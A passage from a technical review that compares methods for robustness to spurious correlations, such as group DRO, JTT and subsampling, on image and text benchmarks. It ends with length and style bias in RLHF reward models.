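| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 84.3 ± 1.8% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 85.6 ± 2.3% |
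| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4% | 86.9 ± 1.1% |

Methods with the same access to group labels showed no statistically significant difference on either image dataset. Group DRO's lead in the four-dataset average comes entirely from MultiNLI. On CelebA, class reweighting, which doesn't require training a first model, did at least as well as JTT. This supports the suspicion that much of JTT's gain on CelebA comes from correcting the label imbalance.

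Group subsampling is also faster than group DRO. An epoch over all four datasets took 5 minutes instead of 39, and finding the best models was about seven times faster overall. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it depends less on regularisation and stays stable during long training runs.

They illustrate this with a linear classifier like the one Sagawa and colleagues analysed, with 1,200 noise features. Subsampling led the classifier to rely on the core feature. Group reweighting also worked, but only with careful early stopping, as the theory of reweighting suggests.

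These results are hard for more complicated methods to beat on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they all depend on a validation set with group labels. They also don't show that ERM is safe by default, because the ERM model that reached 85.5% was the best of 50 settings by a measure that standard training doesn't use.

### Different kinds of shift

Waterbirds has a spurious correlation, but it also has far more landbirds than waterbirds, and a method could improve worst-group accuracy by correcting either imbalance. Yang and colleagues separate these effects by splitting an input into its core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and its attributes *a*, and applying Bayes' rule:

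$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor, the evidence from the core features, stays the same between training and testing. The other two can change, which gives four basic kinds of shift:

- With a spurious correlation, an attribute is much more common with one label than with others in training, which distorts the middle factor.
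- With attribute imbalance, some values of the attribute are rare in training, so the model is less confident on examples that have them.
- With class imbalance, the last factor favours the common label.
- With attribute generalisation, the test data include attribute values that never occurred in training.

By their measurements, Waterbirds has the first three kinds, and CelebA has a spurious correlation and class imbalance. They find only attribute imbalance in MultiNLI, even though Idrissi and colleagues report that 76% of its hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions. Such hypotheses make up only about 7% of the training data, which limits how much the correlation can affect the dataset.

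After training more than 10,000 models, Yang and colleagues concluded that existing methods improve robustness to some kinds of shift but not to others. A method that works on Waterbirds may therefore not help with a different kind of shift.

They also found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other measures, such as worst-case precision. The precision of the label "blond" is the share of people the model labels blond who are blond. On the CelebA training mixture, the group accuracies of Liu and colleagues' ERM model imply a precision of 84%. A model with 88% accuracy on every group would have much higher worst-group accuracy, but its precision would be 56%. Non-blond people are so numerous that a 12% error rate among them produces 16,620 false "blond" labels, compared with 21,355 correct ones. That model could be the worse choice for someone searching a photo collection for blond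 people.

### Very small minority groups

Standard benchmarks have large datasets and balanced validation sets, which make tuning easier than it is in many applications. Delzer and Bender tested harder conditions in their April 2026 reproducibility study. They used 1,000 images per dataset, 800 for training and 200 for validation, with a 98% spurious correlation. Each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The tasks included recognising smiles and blond hair, detecting cancer in tissue samples, and a synthetic task with coloured squares. A ninth test used a naturally skewed set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles.

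They first trained a ResNet18 with ERM from random weights and then applied each method to the trained network. Besides group DRO and DFR, which refits the last layer on balanced data, they tested three methods that use explanations of the model's predictions. P-ClArC removes the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) changes each image just enough to flip the model's prediction. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

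The table gives the mean over the nine tests, calculated from the published results with true group labels.

| Method | Average of the four group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The design put group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage. Most of the uncorrected networks already classified every training image correctly, so group DRO started with losses close to zero. DFR had to reuse training images, usually 32 of them, although its developers recommend new ones. Delzer and Bender acknowledge both points and say they wanted every method to start from the same network and data.

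Unlike the other methods, CFKD used a teacher, a second network trained on a version of the dataset without the spurious correlation, as a substitute for a human expert. Bender also appears to have led the work that introduced CFKD, so the study is less independent on this method than on the others. The study did not test JTT or PDE.

Its most general finding concerns the validation set. If that set has only two images from a minority group, accuracy on the group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on half of the group gets both images right a quarter of the time, so a search over many settings will almost certainly find mediocre models with a perfect score. A better model, right on 80% of the group, gets at least one image wrong 36% of the time.

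The results are noisy. On the smiling task with two minority groups, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with true group labels and 40.8% with automatically inferred ones, even though only 20% of the labels in one inferred minority group were correct. For P-ClArC on one version of the blond-hair task, the network layer with the best validation result did not have the best test result.

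CFKD selects models without group labels by using "feedback accuracy", the share of altered images on which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. A low share means that the model's predictions often flip when only a spurious attribute changes. This method requires a generative model to alter the images and an expert to judge them. Even with this rule, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% on one version of the cancer task.

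### Stronger pretrained vision models

A model trained on far more varied images might rely less on the background from the start. Researchers can test this without further training by using CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. For zero-shot classification, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "photo of a waterbird", and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image's embedding.

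In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) evaluated 11 pretrained models on 9 benchmarks and found that zero-shot classification can fail badly on some groups. They then kept CLIP's embeddings fixed and trained small classifiers on top. An adapter is a two-layer network that transforms the image embedding before it is compared with the text.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, CLIP ResNet50 | Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-L/14 | CelebA, CLIP ResNet50 | CelebA, CLIP ViT-L/14 |
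|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% | 25.7% | 74.0% | 62.1% |
| Zero-shot, prompts that name the group | 55.9% | 27.4% | 70.8% | 72.4% |
| Linear classifier, ERM | 7.9% | 65.9% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| Adapter, ERM | 60.8% | 78.4% | 36.1% | 36.7% |
| DFR with inferred groups, subsampled | 63.9% | 51.9% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 84.6% |

ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, was worse than the ResNet50 at zero-shot classification on both datasets, but better on both with a linear classifier trained by ERM on its embeddings. On CelebA, zero-shot classification with the ResNet50 reached 74.0%, while a linear classifier trained by ERM on the skewed data reached only 11.9%.

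The contrastive adapter, Zhang and Ré's own method, resembles JTT with zero-shot CLIP as the first model. It selects images that CLIP misclassifies and pulls their embeddings towards those of correctly classified images from the same class. Let *z* be the adapted embedding of such an image, $z_p$ the embeddings of *P* correctly classified images from its class, and $z_m$ those of its nearest neighbours from other classes. The loss is

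$$\ell = -\frac{1}{P} \sum_{p} \log \frac{e^{\,z \cdot z_p / \tau}}{e^{\,z \cdot z_p / \tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\,z \cdot z_m / \tau}}$$

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar embeddings. A misclassified waterbird on land thus moves closer to waterbirds on water and away from landbirds on land. The method adds ordinary cross-entropy on batches with equal numbers of correctly classified and misclassified images.

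Since CLIP does not change, its embeddings must already contain most of the information about the bird. This agrees with the evidence from last-layer retraining. The adapter also needs little data. Trained on 100 Waterbirds images, only one of them from the smallest group, it was 20.8 points better than zero-shot classification.

Pretraining therefore provides useful features, but it does not remove the need for balancing or labels. Zhang and Ré tuned their method on validation data with group labels, as Liu and colleagues did for JTT. Zhang and Ré's results are from 2022, so they do not establish how newer vision models behave.

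### Several spurious attributes at once

Waterbirds has one known spurious attribute, but real data can have several. Delzer and Bender chose to study one at a time but still found others. When they tried to infer groups by gender in their blond-hair data, their tool often grouped the photographs by background colour. In the tissue samples, it picked out a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue.

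Removing the influence of one attribute can increase a model's reliance on another. Yang and colleagues show that if the attributes are independent, both overall and given the core features and label, the middle factor in their formula becomes a product with one term per attribute:

$$\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} = \prod_i \frac{P(a_i \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a_i \mid x_{\text{core}})}$$

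Balancing the data on one attribute sets that attribute's term to 1 and leaves the other terms unchanged. The other attributes can then affect training more, because the first one no longer explains most of the labels.

Suppose that the background matches the bird in 95% of images and that a watermark independently matches it in 90%. A model that has learned the background gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that matches the background. Its probability for the wrong label is therefore 0.05 on most images and 0.95 on the exceptions, or 0.095 on average. The gradient on the watermark is proportional to this average times (2 × 0.90 − 1), which is 0.095 × 0.8 = 0.076. If the data are balanced across backgrounds, the average probability for the wrong label starts at 0.5, so the initial gradient on the watermark is 0.4, about five times as large.

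The PoE experiments on text give mixed evidence on how much this matters. Debiasing with a hypothesis-only model slightly worsened HANS results in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments but improved them in He and colleagues' experiments.

Methods that use group labels run short of examples in the rarest groups as the number of attributes grows. Two binary attributes and two classes make eight groups. Suppose each attribute were correlated with the class, and 5% of the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set were exceptions to each correlation. If the exceptions were independent, only about three waterbirds would be exceptions to both, and a subset with equal numbers from all eight groups would have about 24 images.

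Ordinary worst-group accuracy cannot reveal the problem either, because it covers only the groups someone has defined. In the watermark example, a model could stop using the background and rely entirely on the watermark. If the watermark still matched the bird in 90% of test images from each of the four usual groups, its worst-group accuracy would be about 90%, nearly the same as group DRO's best result on Waterbirds.

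## Transfer to text classification

Group DRO, JTT and PDE do not require image inputs. Researchers have applied them to text with few changes, mostly by fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI or CivilComments. The groups are harder to define than on Waterbirds because someone has to decide which words or topics count as the spurious attribute.

### Marking an attribute in text

For MultiNLI, the spurious attribute is negation, which Sagawa and colleagues identify with a list of four words (*nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing*). The list is very easy to apply, but it ignores meaning. It misses paraphrases such as "failed to", and it marks "There is no doubt that she won" as negation even though that sentence affirms that she won. The hypothesis that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the attribute, "Neither Vrenna nor myself have ever fought him", contains none of the four words.

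A longer list finds more negations but predicts the label less well. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses 21 words, including "not" and contractions such as "don't". Its rule marks 32% of contradictions, about twice as many as the four-word list, but only 53% of the hypotheses it marks are contradictions, compared with 76% for the shorter list. The code matches exact strings, so it misses "Nothing" at the start of a sentence and "nothing" followed by a full stop.

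Negation accounts for only a small part of the label information in a hypothesis. A rule that labels a hypothesis "contradiction" if it contains one of the four negation words, and "entailment" otherwise, would be right on about 38% of the MultiNLI training set, while He and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier reached 52.5%. On SNLI, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) reports 61.6% for a hypothesis-only classifier, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The other clues must be in different words and phrasing, which balancing the negation groups does not directly address.

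For CivilComments, annotators record which of the eight identities a comment mentions. They can recognise a reference like "the people at that mosque", which searching for the names of religions would miss. But the labels don't cover a comment's tone or its author's dialect. If a model treated a dialect as a sign of toxicity, its errors would fall across the existing groups, and worst-group accuracy might not reveal the problem.

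*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) replaces the fixed group labels in group DRO with probabilities and tests the method on both datasets. This can help when an example's group is unclear, but someone still has to choose the attribute.

### From sixteen overlapping groups to four

The CivilComments comment "She hates men because that's what her mother taught her" is labeled "toxic" and mentions both male and female identities. It therefore belongs to two of the sixteen groups, but group DRO requires exactly one group per example.

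Giving every combination of identities its own group would remove the overlap but create 2⁸ × 2 = 512 groups, because each of the eight identities can be present or absent and there are two labels. Many of these groups would contain few comments or none. The sixteen groups also leave out every comment that mentions no identity, so training on them alone would exclude much of the data.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained group DRO on four merged groups, formed by combining each label with whether a comment mentions *any* of the eight identities. They still measured worst-group accuracy on the original sixteen groups.

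Merging identities into one attribute hides differences between them. The ERM model correctly classified 57.4% of toxic comments that mention Christians and 74.6% of those that mention Black people, but group DRO uses only the average loss over all toxic comments that mention any identity. The choice of attribute seems to matter little, however. Koh and colleagues, who created the WILDS version of the dataset, trained a group DRO model using only mentions of Black people as the attribute, and its worst-group accuracy was 0.3 points higher than that of the model trained on the merged groups.

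Some papers also use the four merged groups for evaluation. Examples are *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) and, in an additional experiment, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Their results on the merged groups are not directly comparable with accuracies on the sixteen groups.

### Results on the two datasets

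The table gives the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report.

| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.9% | 82.4% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| CVaR DRO | 68.0% | 82.0% | 60.5% | 92.5% |
| LfF | 70.2% | 80.8% | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| JTT | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

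The share of the gap between ERM and group DRO that JTT closes is

$$\frac{72.6 - 67.9}{77.7 - 67.9} = 48\% \;\text{ on MultiNLI}, \qquad \frac{69.3 - 57.4}{69.9 - 57.4} = 95\% \;\text{ on CivilComments}$$

compared with 75% on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA. The MultiNLI share combines results from two teams, because group DRO's 77.7% comes from Sagawa and colleagues, whose own ERM model reached 66.4%. On CivilComments, the group DRO model did not include the adjustment for group size, so a more thoroughly tuned one might have left JTT further behind.

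### MultiNLI: why group labels help more

Fixed weights did not improve worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled the six groups equally often, it was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM. With standard deviations of 1.6 points, the two results are hard to tell apart, but both are far below group DRO's.

The team suggests that upweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Equal sampling makes each entailment example with negation count about 44 times as much as one without it, even though ERM already did better on entailment with negation than on two of the larger groups. Unlike fixed weights, group DRO can reduce a group's weight once its loss has fallen.

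Balanced sampling may nevertheless be part of group DRO's success. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) left it out, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was only 70.3%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. The worst group in both cases was neutral pairs with negation, which make up 1% of the training set. Without balanced sampling, many small batches contain no such pair, so a large weight on that group has no effect on those batches. Group DRO also lowered accuracy on entailment pairs with negation, from 81.4% with ERM to 76.2%.

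Regularisation works differently on text than on photographs. Sagawa and colleagues tried L2 penalties from 0.01 to 10 on BERT, and none did better than the default of no penalty. Early stopping did help group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.7% after 3 epochs, compared with 66.0% for ERM, but after 20 epochs it was 66.4%, about the same as ERM's 65.7%. Group DRO's training accuracy on its worst group was 83.3% after 3 epochs and 99.0% after 20, so at 3 epochs there were still losses for the group weights to act on.

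Early stopping did not hurt ERM on MultiNLI, although it had lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%. The amount of training probably explains much of this difference. One pass through Waterbirds covers 4,795 images, while three passes through MultiNLI cover more than 600,000 sentence pairs. After those three passes, ERM classified 91.5% of the MultiNLI training examples correctly.

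JTT has a different difficulty because most of its first model's errors are unrelated to negation. The error set contains 67.1% of the neutral pairs with negation, but these pairs make up only 2.2% of the set. Dividing their recall by their enrichment gives the size of the error set, about 30% of the training data. The enrichment figures for all six groups imply that about 96% of the errors contain no negation word.

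On MultiNLI, JTT's second stage counts each error six times. By the same calculation, this raises the share of neutral pairs with negation only from 1.0% to 1.7%. But it does weaken the spurious correlation between negation and contradiction. Contradictions fall from 76% to about 53% of hypotheses with a negation word and rise from 30% to 36% of those without one. Negation still helps predict the label, which is consistent with JTT's partial gain.

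### CivilComments: mostly a label imbalance

On CivilComments, JTT comes close to group DRO without identifying the spurious attribute. Its error set contains 96.9% of the toxic comments that mention Christians, the group on which ERM does worst, but also nearly the same share of the toxic comments that mention any other identity. Enrichment is between 8.48 and 8.58 for all eight toxic groups and between 0.03 and 0.09 for the non-toxic ones. The first model must therefore have classified almost every comment as non-toxic, which makes its error set nearly identical to the set of toxic comments.

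Counting these errors six times raises the toxic share of the training data from about 11% to just over 40%, which is close to balancing the two labels. Label balancing can be done without a first model or any knowledge of identities, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it achieves worst-group accuracy comparable to group DRO's on this dataset.

Group DRO's gain looks much the same when broken down by the four merged groups. The table uses results from *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*.

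| Comments | ERM | Group DRO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 96.6% | 92.9% | −3.7 |
| Non-toxic, identity | 92.1% | 88.3% | −3.8 |
| Toxic, no identity | 69.4% | 77.9% | +8.5 |
| Toxic, identity | 56.3% | 65.1% | +8.8 |

Group DRO made the model predict "toxic" more often, by almost the same amount whether or not a comment mentioned an identity, so the gap between the two kinds of comment hardly changed for either label. ERM's errors again show no simple reliance on identity mentions, since it did 13 points worse on toxic comments that mention an identity than on those that do not.

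Reducing a model's reliance on identities can lower its worst-group accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava trained PoE on CivilComments with two different bias-only models, one using rules that mostly detect identities and the other using ten single-word insults. With the identity rules, the main model was more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic comments for all eight identities. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model that used insults. Since ERM does worst on toxic comments, a method that detects more toxicity can score higher on the benchmark than one that removes the spurious correlation.

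### Progressive data expansion on comments

Deng and colleagues report the highest worst-group accuracy on CivilComments for PDE. The table shows their own runs.

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.2% | 92.2% |
| Subsampling | 64.7% | 83.7% |
| Group DRO | 69.4% | 89.6% |
| PDE after warm-up | 67.7% | 78.8% |
| PDE | 71.5% | 86.3% |

PDE's worst-group accuracy is 2.1 points higher than group DRO's, but its average accuracy is 3.3 points lower. Deng and colleagues did not include a label-balanced baseline, so it is unclear how much of PDE's gain comes from balancing the identities.

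The stage after the warm-up raised average accuracy on comments by 7.5 points but hardly changed it on the photographs in Waterbirds and CelebA. A small balanced subset may be too narrow for comments, which vary widely in topic and wording. Training only on such a subset also gave unstable worst-group accuracy, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Deng and colleagues did not test PDE on MultiNLI.

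### Rules proposed by a language model

Word lists require someone to suspect an attribute first. Ravuru and Srivastava automate this step with a large language model. Their method, UNMASK, works as follows:

1. The language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. On MultiNLI, this and the removal of faulty or duplicate rules reduced 625 candidates to 10.
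3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
4. If these edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, the pattern counts as one the classifier uses.
5. The confirmed rules then define groups for refitting the last layer on balanced data.

Word lists show correlations in the data, but a correlation does not prove that a model relies on it. Steps 3 and 4 address this weakness. On MultiNLI, the method found patterns for word overlap and negation without being given either in advance. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by about 8 points. These effects are upper limits, because an edit often removes several patterns at once and may change other properties of the text.

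On CivilComments, six of the ten rules name identities, and together they cover all eight official identity labels except male and female. Refitting BERT's last layer on the resulting groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 59.0% for ERM. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% with human group labels, so the generated rules seem to be an adequate substitute on this benchmark.

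But the rule with the largest effect detects insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar argument about film reviews, where they treat words of praise as an expression of the label rather than a spurious attribute, and their method correctly rejected such words. They also acknowledge that a rule of this form cannot express topic or style, so UNMASK doesn't solve the problem of tone and dialect.

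### Does better pretraining remove the problem?

RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained longer on more text. In experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava, its advantage over BERT depended on the spurious attribute. With standard training, RoBERTa reached 74.5% accuracy on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, compared with 52.4% for BERT. On CivilComments, RoBERTa had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT, 55.7% compared with 59.0%.

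Pretraining on ordinary text may teach a model that word order changes meaning, but it does not similarly correct for how annotators judge comments about identities. Ravuru and Srivastava write that stronger pretraining overcomes the word-overlap heuristic, but their edits show that RoBERTa still uses all three overlap patterns as well as negation. Of the ten patterns they tested on MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six.

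Debiasing still improved both models. The best method on HANS, a reweighted form of PoE, added 12.6 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa. On CivilComments, refitting the last layer added 12.9 points for BERT and 16.5 for RoBERTa. No method was best on both tasks, and refitting the last layer did not improve on ERM for natural language inference. JTT lowered the accuracy of models trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, from 80.1% to 75.4% for BERT and from 84.3% to 81.9% for RoBERTa.

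Ravuru and Srivastava did not test group DRO, and they left JTT out on CivilComments because their ERM model misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few for upweighting to work. Liu and colleagues had avoided this problem by training JTT's first model with plain SGD for two epochs, which left it weak enough to miss nearly all toxic comments. A stronger pretrained model can make JTT harder to use if it quickly fits the exceptions to the spurious pattern.

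The success of last-layer retraining on comments agrees with a broader comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, which includes BERT on both text datasets. They trained networks with ERM, group DRO and two reweighting methods, then refitted each network's last layer on balanced held-out data. After refitting, no specialised method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points. They conclude that group DRO mainly improves how the last layer weights the features and does little to improve the features themselves. For a pretrained text model, it may therefore be enough to train normally and use the group labels only to refit the last layer.

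Evidence on much larger models is less direct. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with a spurious attribute in 10% or 90% of the examples. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, raising the share from 10% to 90% lowered the largest model's accuracy on one instruction-following task from 42.4% to 38.2% and the smallest model's from 37.4% to 35.8%. After supervised fine-tuning on the 90% data, the largest model had the lowest accuracy of the three, at 31.4%.

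Model size therefore gave no consistent protection on this task. The figures are overall accuracies for generated answers, so they cannot be compared with the worst-group results for BERT. The study also compares general training objectives, and it remains unknown whether group DRO or JTT would improve classifiers built on models of this size.

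## Language models and reward models

Chat models depend on another kind of classifier. A reward model scores a written answer, and a developer then trains a language model to produce answers with high scores, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has chosen the better one. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the usual Bradley-Terry model gives the chosen answer $y^+$ the following probability of beating the rejected answer $y^-$:

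$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability.

The core feature is the quality of the answer, and the best-known spurious attribute is its length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from Singhal and colleagues in which the longer answer is preferred in 56–63% of the pairs in open preference datasets. Although this imbalance is mild, the rewards given by models trained on such data correlate strongly with length. Reward models can also learn to favour lists, bold text, a confident tone or flattery.

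### Preference pairs as groups

When the spurious attribute is length, preference pairs fall into two groups, those in which the person preferred the longer answer and those in which the person preferred the shorter one. The order of the answers doesn't create more groups, because the reward model scores each answer separately. A program can assign pairs to these groups by counting words, so no one has to label them by hand.

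Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 600 with the longer answer preferred and 400 with the shorter one preferred. A reward model that could use only length would learn to give the longer answer a 60% chance of winning. Its loss would be 0.51 on the first group and 0.92 on the second. The four methods would change training as follows:

- Group DRO would shift weight towards the group with the higher loss. From equal weights and with a step size of 0.5, one update gives the shorter-preferred group 55% of the weight, so each of its pairs counts about 1.8 times as much as a longer-preferred pair.
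- PDE would warm up on 400 pairs from each group and then add the other 200 in small steps. All of these favour the longer answer.
- JTT's first model would misrank all 400 shorter-preferred pairs if it relied only on length. Counting them 1.5 times would balance the groups. Counting them six times, as JTT does on MultiNLI, would make the shorter answer the winner in 80% of the data and teach the opposite bias.
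- PoE would add a length-only model's scores to those of the main model during training. If the main model is undecided, its gradient towards longer answers is 600 × 0.4 and its gradient towards shorter ones is 400 × 0.6, so the two cancel.

The shorter-preferred group is far larger than the minority groups in Waterbirds, so there are plenty of exceptions to learn from. Defining the groups is more of a problem. "Longer" treats a difference of one word like a difference of 500. In the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, 17,029 of 74,508 pairs, almost a quarter, differ by fewer than 30 words, so their group labels carry little information about length. Dividing the pairs into several ranges of length difference would help, but someone has to choose the boundaries.

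Word counts can't identify flattery, so researchers have planted it in the data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to create an artificial correlation between agreement and correct answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) similarly contaminated part of a preference dataset. A standard reward model trained on that dataset was generally the least accurate of the models compared when tested on natural examples, particularly when contamination was high. A planted phrase allows examples to be grouped exactly, but real flattery rarely uses a fixed phrase.

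### Product of experts against length bias

Of the four methods, product of experts (PoE) has been tested most directly on length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a 560-million-parameter bias-only model. They expected a small model with a higher learning rate to pick up simple patterns such as length, and they added random noise to its word embeddings to disrupt the meaning of the text. They then used the main reward model alone to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

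The table shows the average length of the answers that their Alpaca-based language model gave to prompts from two preference datasets.

| Average answer length | HH | rm-static |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 513 | 532 |
| After training with an ordinary reward model | 689 | 721 |
| After training with the PoE reward model | 586 | 617 |

PoE prevented somewhat more than half of the growth in length. The paper gives no unit for length, but it cannot be output tokens, which the team capped at 512. Human annotators compared PoE's answers with those from ordinary training and gave PoE a win rate of 57.5%, counting a tie as half a win. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison used a limited number of samples.

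Other measurements are less favourable. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.15 for the Alpaca-based reward model, and from 0.39 to 0.30 for one based on BLOOMZ, another language model. Reward scores for the PoE-trained language models were mixed, although the paper claims they were higher. On HH, the Alpaca-based language model scored slightly lower than its ordinary counterpart, even under the PoE reward model.

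It is also doubtful that the bias-only model learned only length. When Shen and colleagues varied the size of the models, the bias-only model ranked 56.4% of pairs correctly at 560 million parameters and 66.7% at 7.1 billion. The main model was less than one percentage point more accurate at every size. A bias-only model that is nearly as accurate as the main one has probably learned much of what makes an answer good. Larger bias-only models caused the same problem on HANS. A bias-only model given only the word count would avoid this, but the paper does not include one.

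The printed loss also differs from the PoE loss. It takes logarithms of the two models' rewards, but many of the published rewards are negative, so the team probably ran something slightly different. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a second model can reduce length bias than it is for the exact formula. Later work treats the method mainly as a baseline for length bias, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* left it out of its flattery experiments for that reason.

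### Reweighting pairs by their measured effect

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, comes close to a worst-group test for style. Each answer has three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Every version of the better answer is paired with every version of the worse one, and the nine combinations are grouped into three splits. In the Easy split the better answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the worse answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on all three.

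In September 2026, Wang and colleagues used these splits to reweight the training data of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model's weights. If the copies with a lower loss on a particular training pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard split. They recorded these relationships in a matrix $\hat{\chi}$, with one row per split and one column per training pair, and calculated the weight of pair *j* as

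$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha \left(\hat{\chi}^{\dagger} d\mu\right)_j$$

where $\hat{\chi}^{\dagger}$ is the matrix's pseudo-inverse, α sets the strength of the change and *dμ* lists the desired changes in loss. Their main target was (2, −1, −2), which means a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. About 5.3% of the pairs received negative weights. For these, the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers, so the new model learned the opposite of what the annotator had chosen.

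| RM-Bench accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted, one target per split | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Reweighted, separate targets for five subject areas | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

The original model did worse than guessing on the Hard split. Reweighting raised its accuracy there by 14.2 points but lowered it by 14.0 points on the Easy split. The model had become less biased towards elaborate answers but no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Using separate targets for each subject area improved overall accuracy by 1.7 points. But on RewardBench 2, which has different prompts, this version lost 4.3 points and the simpler one lost 1.4.

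The comparison with other methods is uneven. Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark to set the target and measure the result, which is like tuning on the test set. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The closest earlier method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model. It gained up to 10.3 points on the Hard split with features found in independent data, and up to 13.2 with features found in RM-Bench itself, but on different reward models.

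Reweighting by length alone did far worse. It overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and it lowered performance on RewardBench 2 more. This is not a fair test of balancing the two length groups, because Wang and colleagues chose the weights to match the spread of their own method's weights, not to balance the groups. But the result fits their finding that length explains only a small part of their method's weights, with a correlation of −0.23 between a pair's weight and its difference in word count.

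The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters and, to some extent, in a Llama model. This suggests that the weights reflect properties of the data as well as of the particular model.

### When style is part of quality

Detail can make an answer better, whereas the background of a photo has no bearing on whether the bird in it is a waterbird. A method that ignores this difference can improve accuracy in one subject area and reduce it in another. On ordinary chat prompts, reweighting with one target per split raised accuracy on the Hard split from 29.9% to 65.9%, but on harmless requests that a model ought to answer, it lowered accuracy on the Easy split from 96.3% to 52.2%.

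Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred answer was a full reply and the rejected one was a short refusal. They confirmed the explanation with an ablation. A method that balances longer-preferred and shorter-preferred pairs across the whole dataset could do the same damage, because it doesn't account for where length is informative. Balancing within each kind of request is a possible remedy, but it requires more groups.

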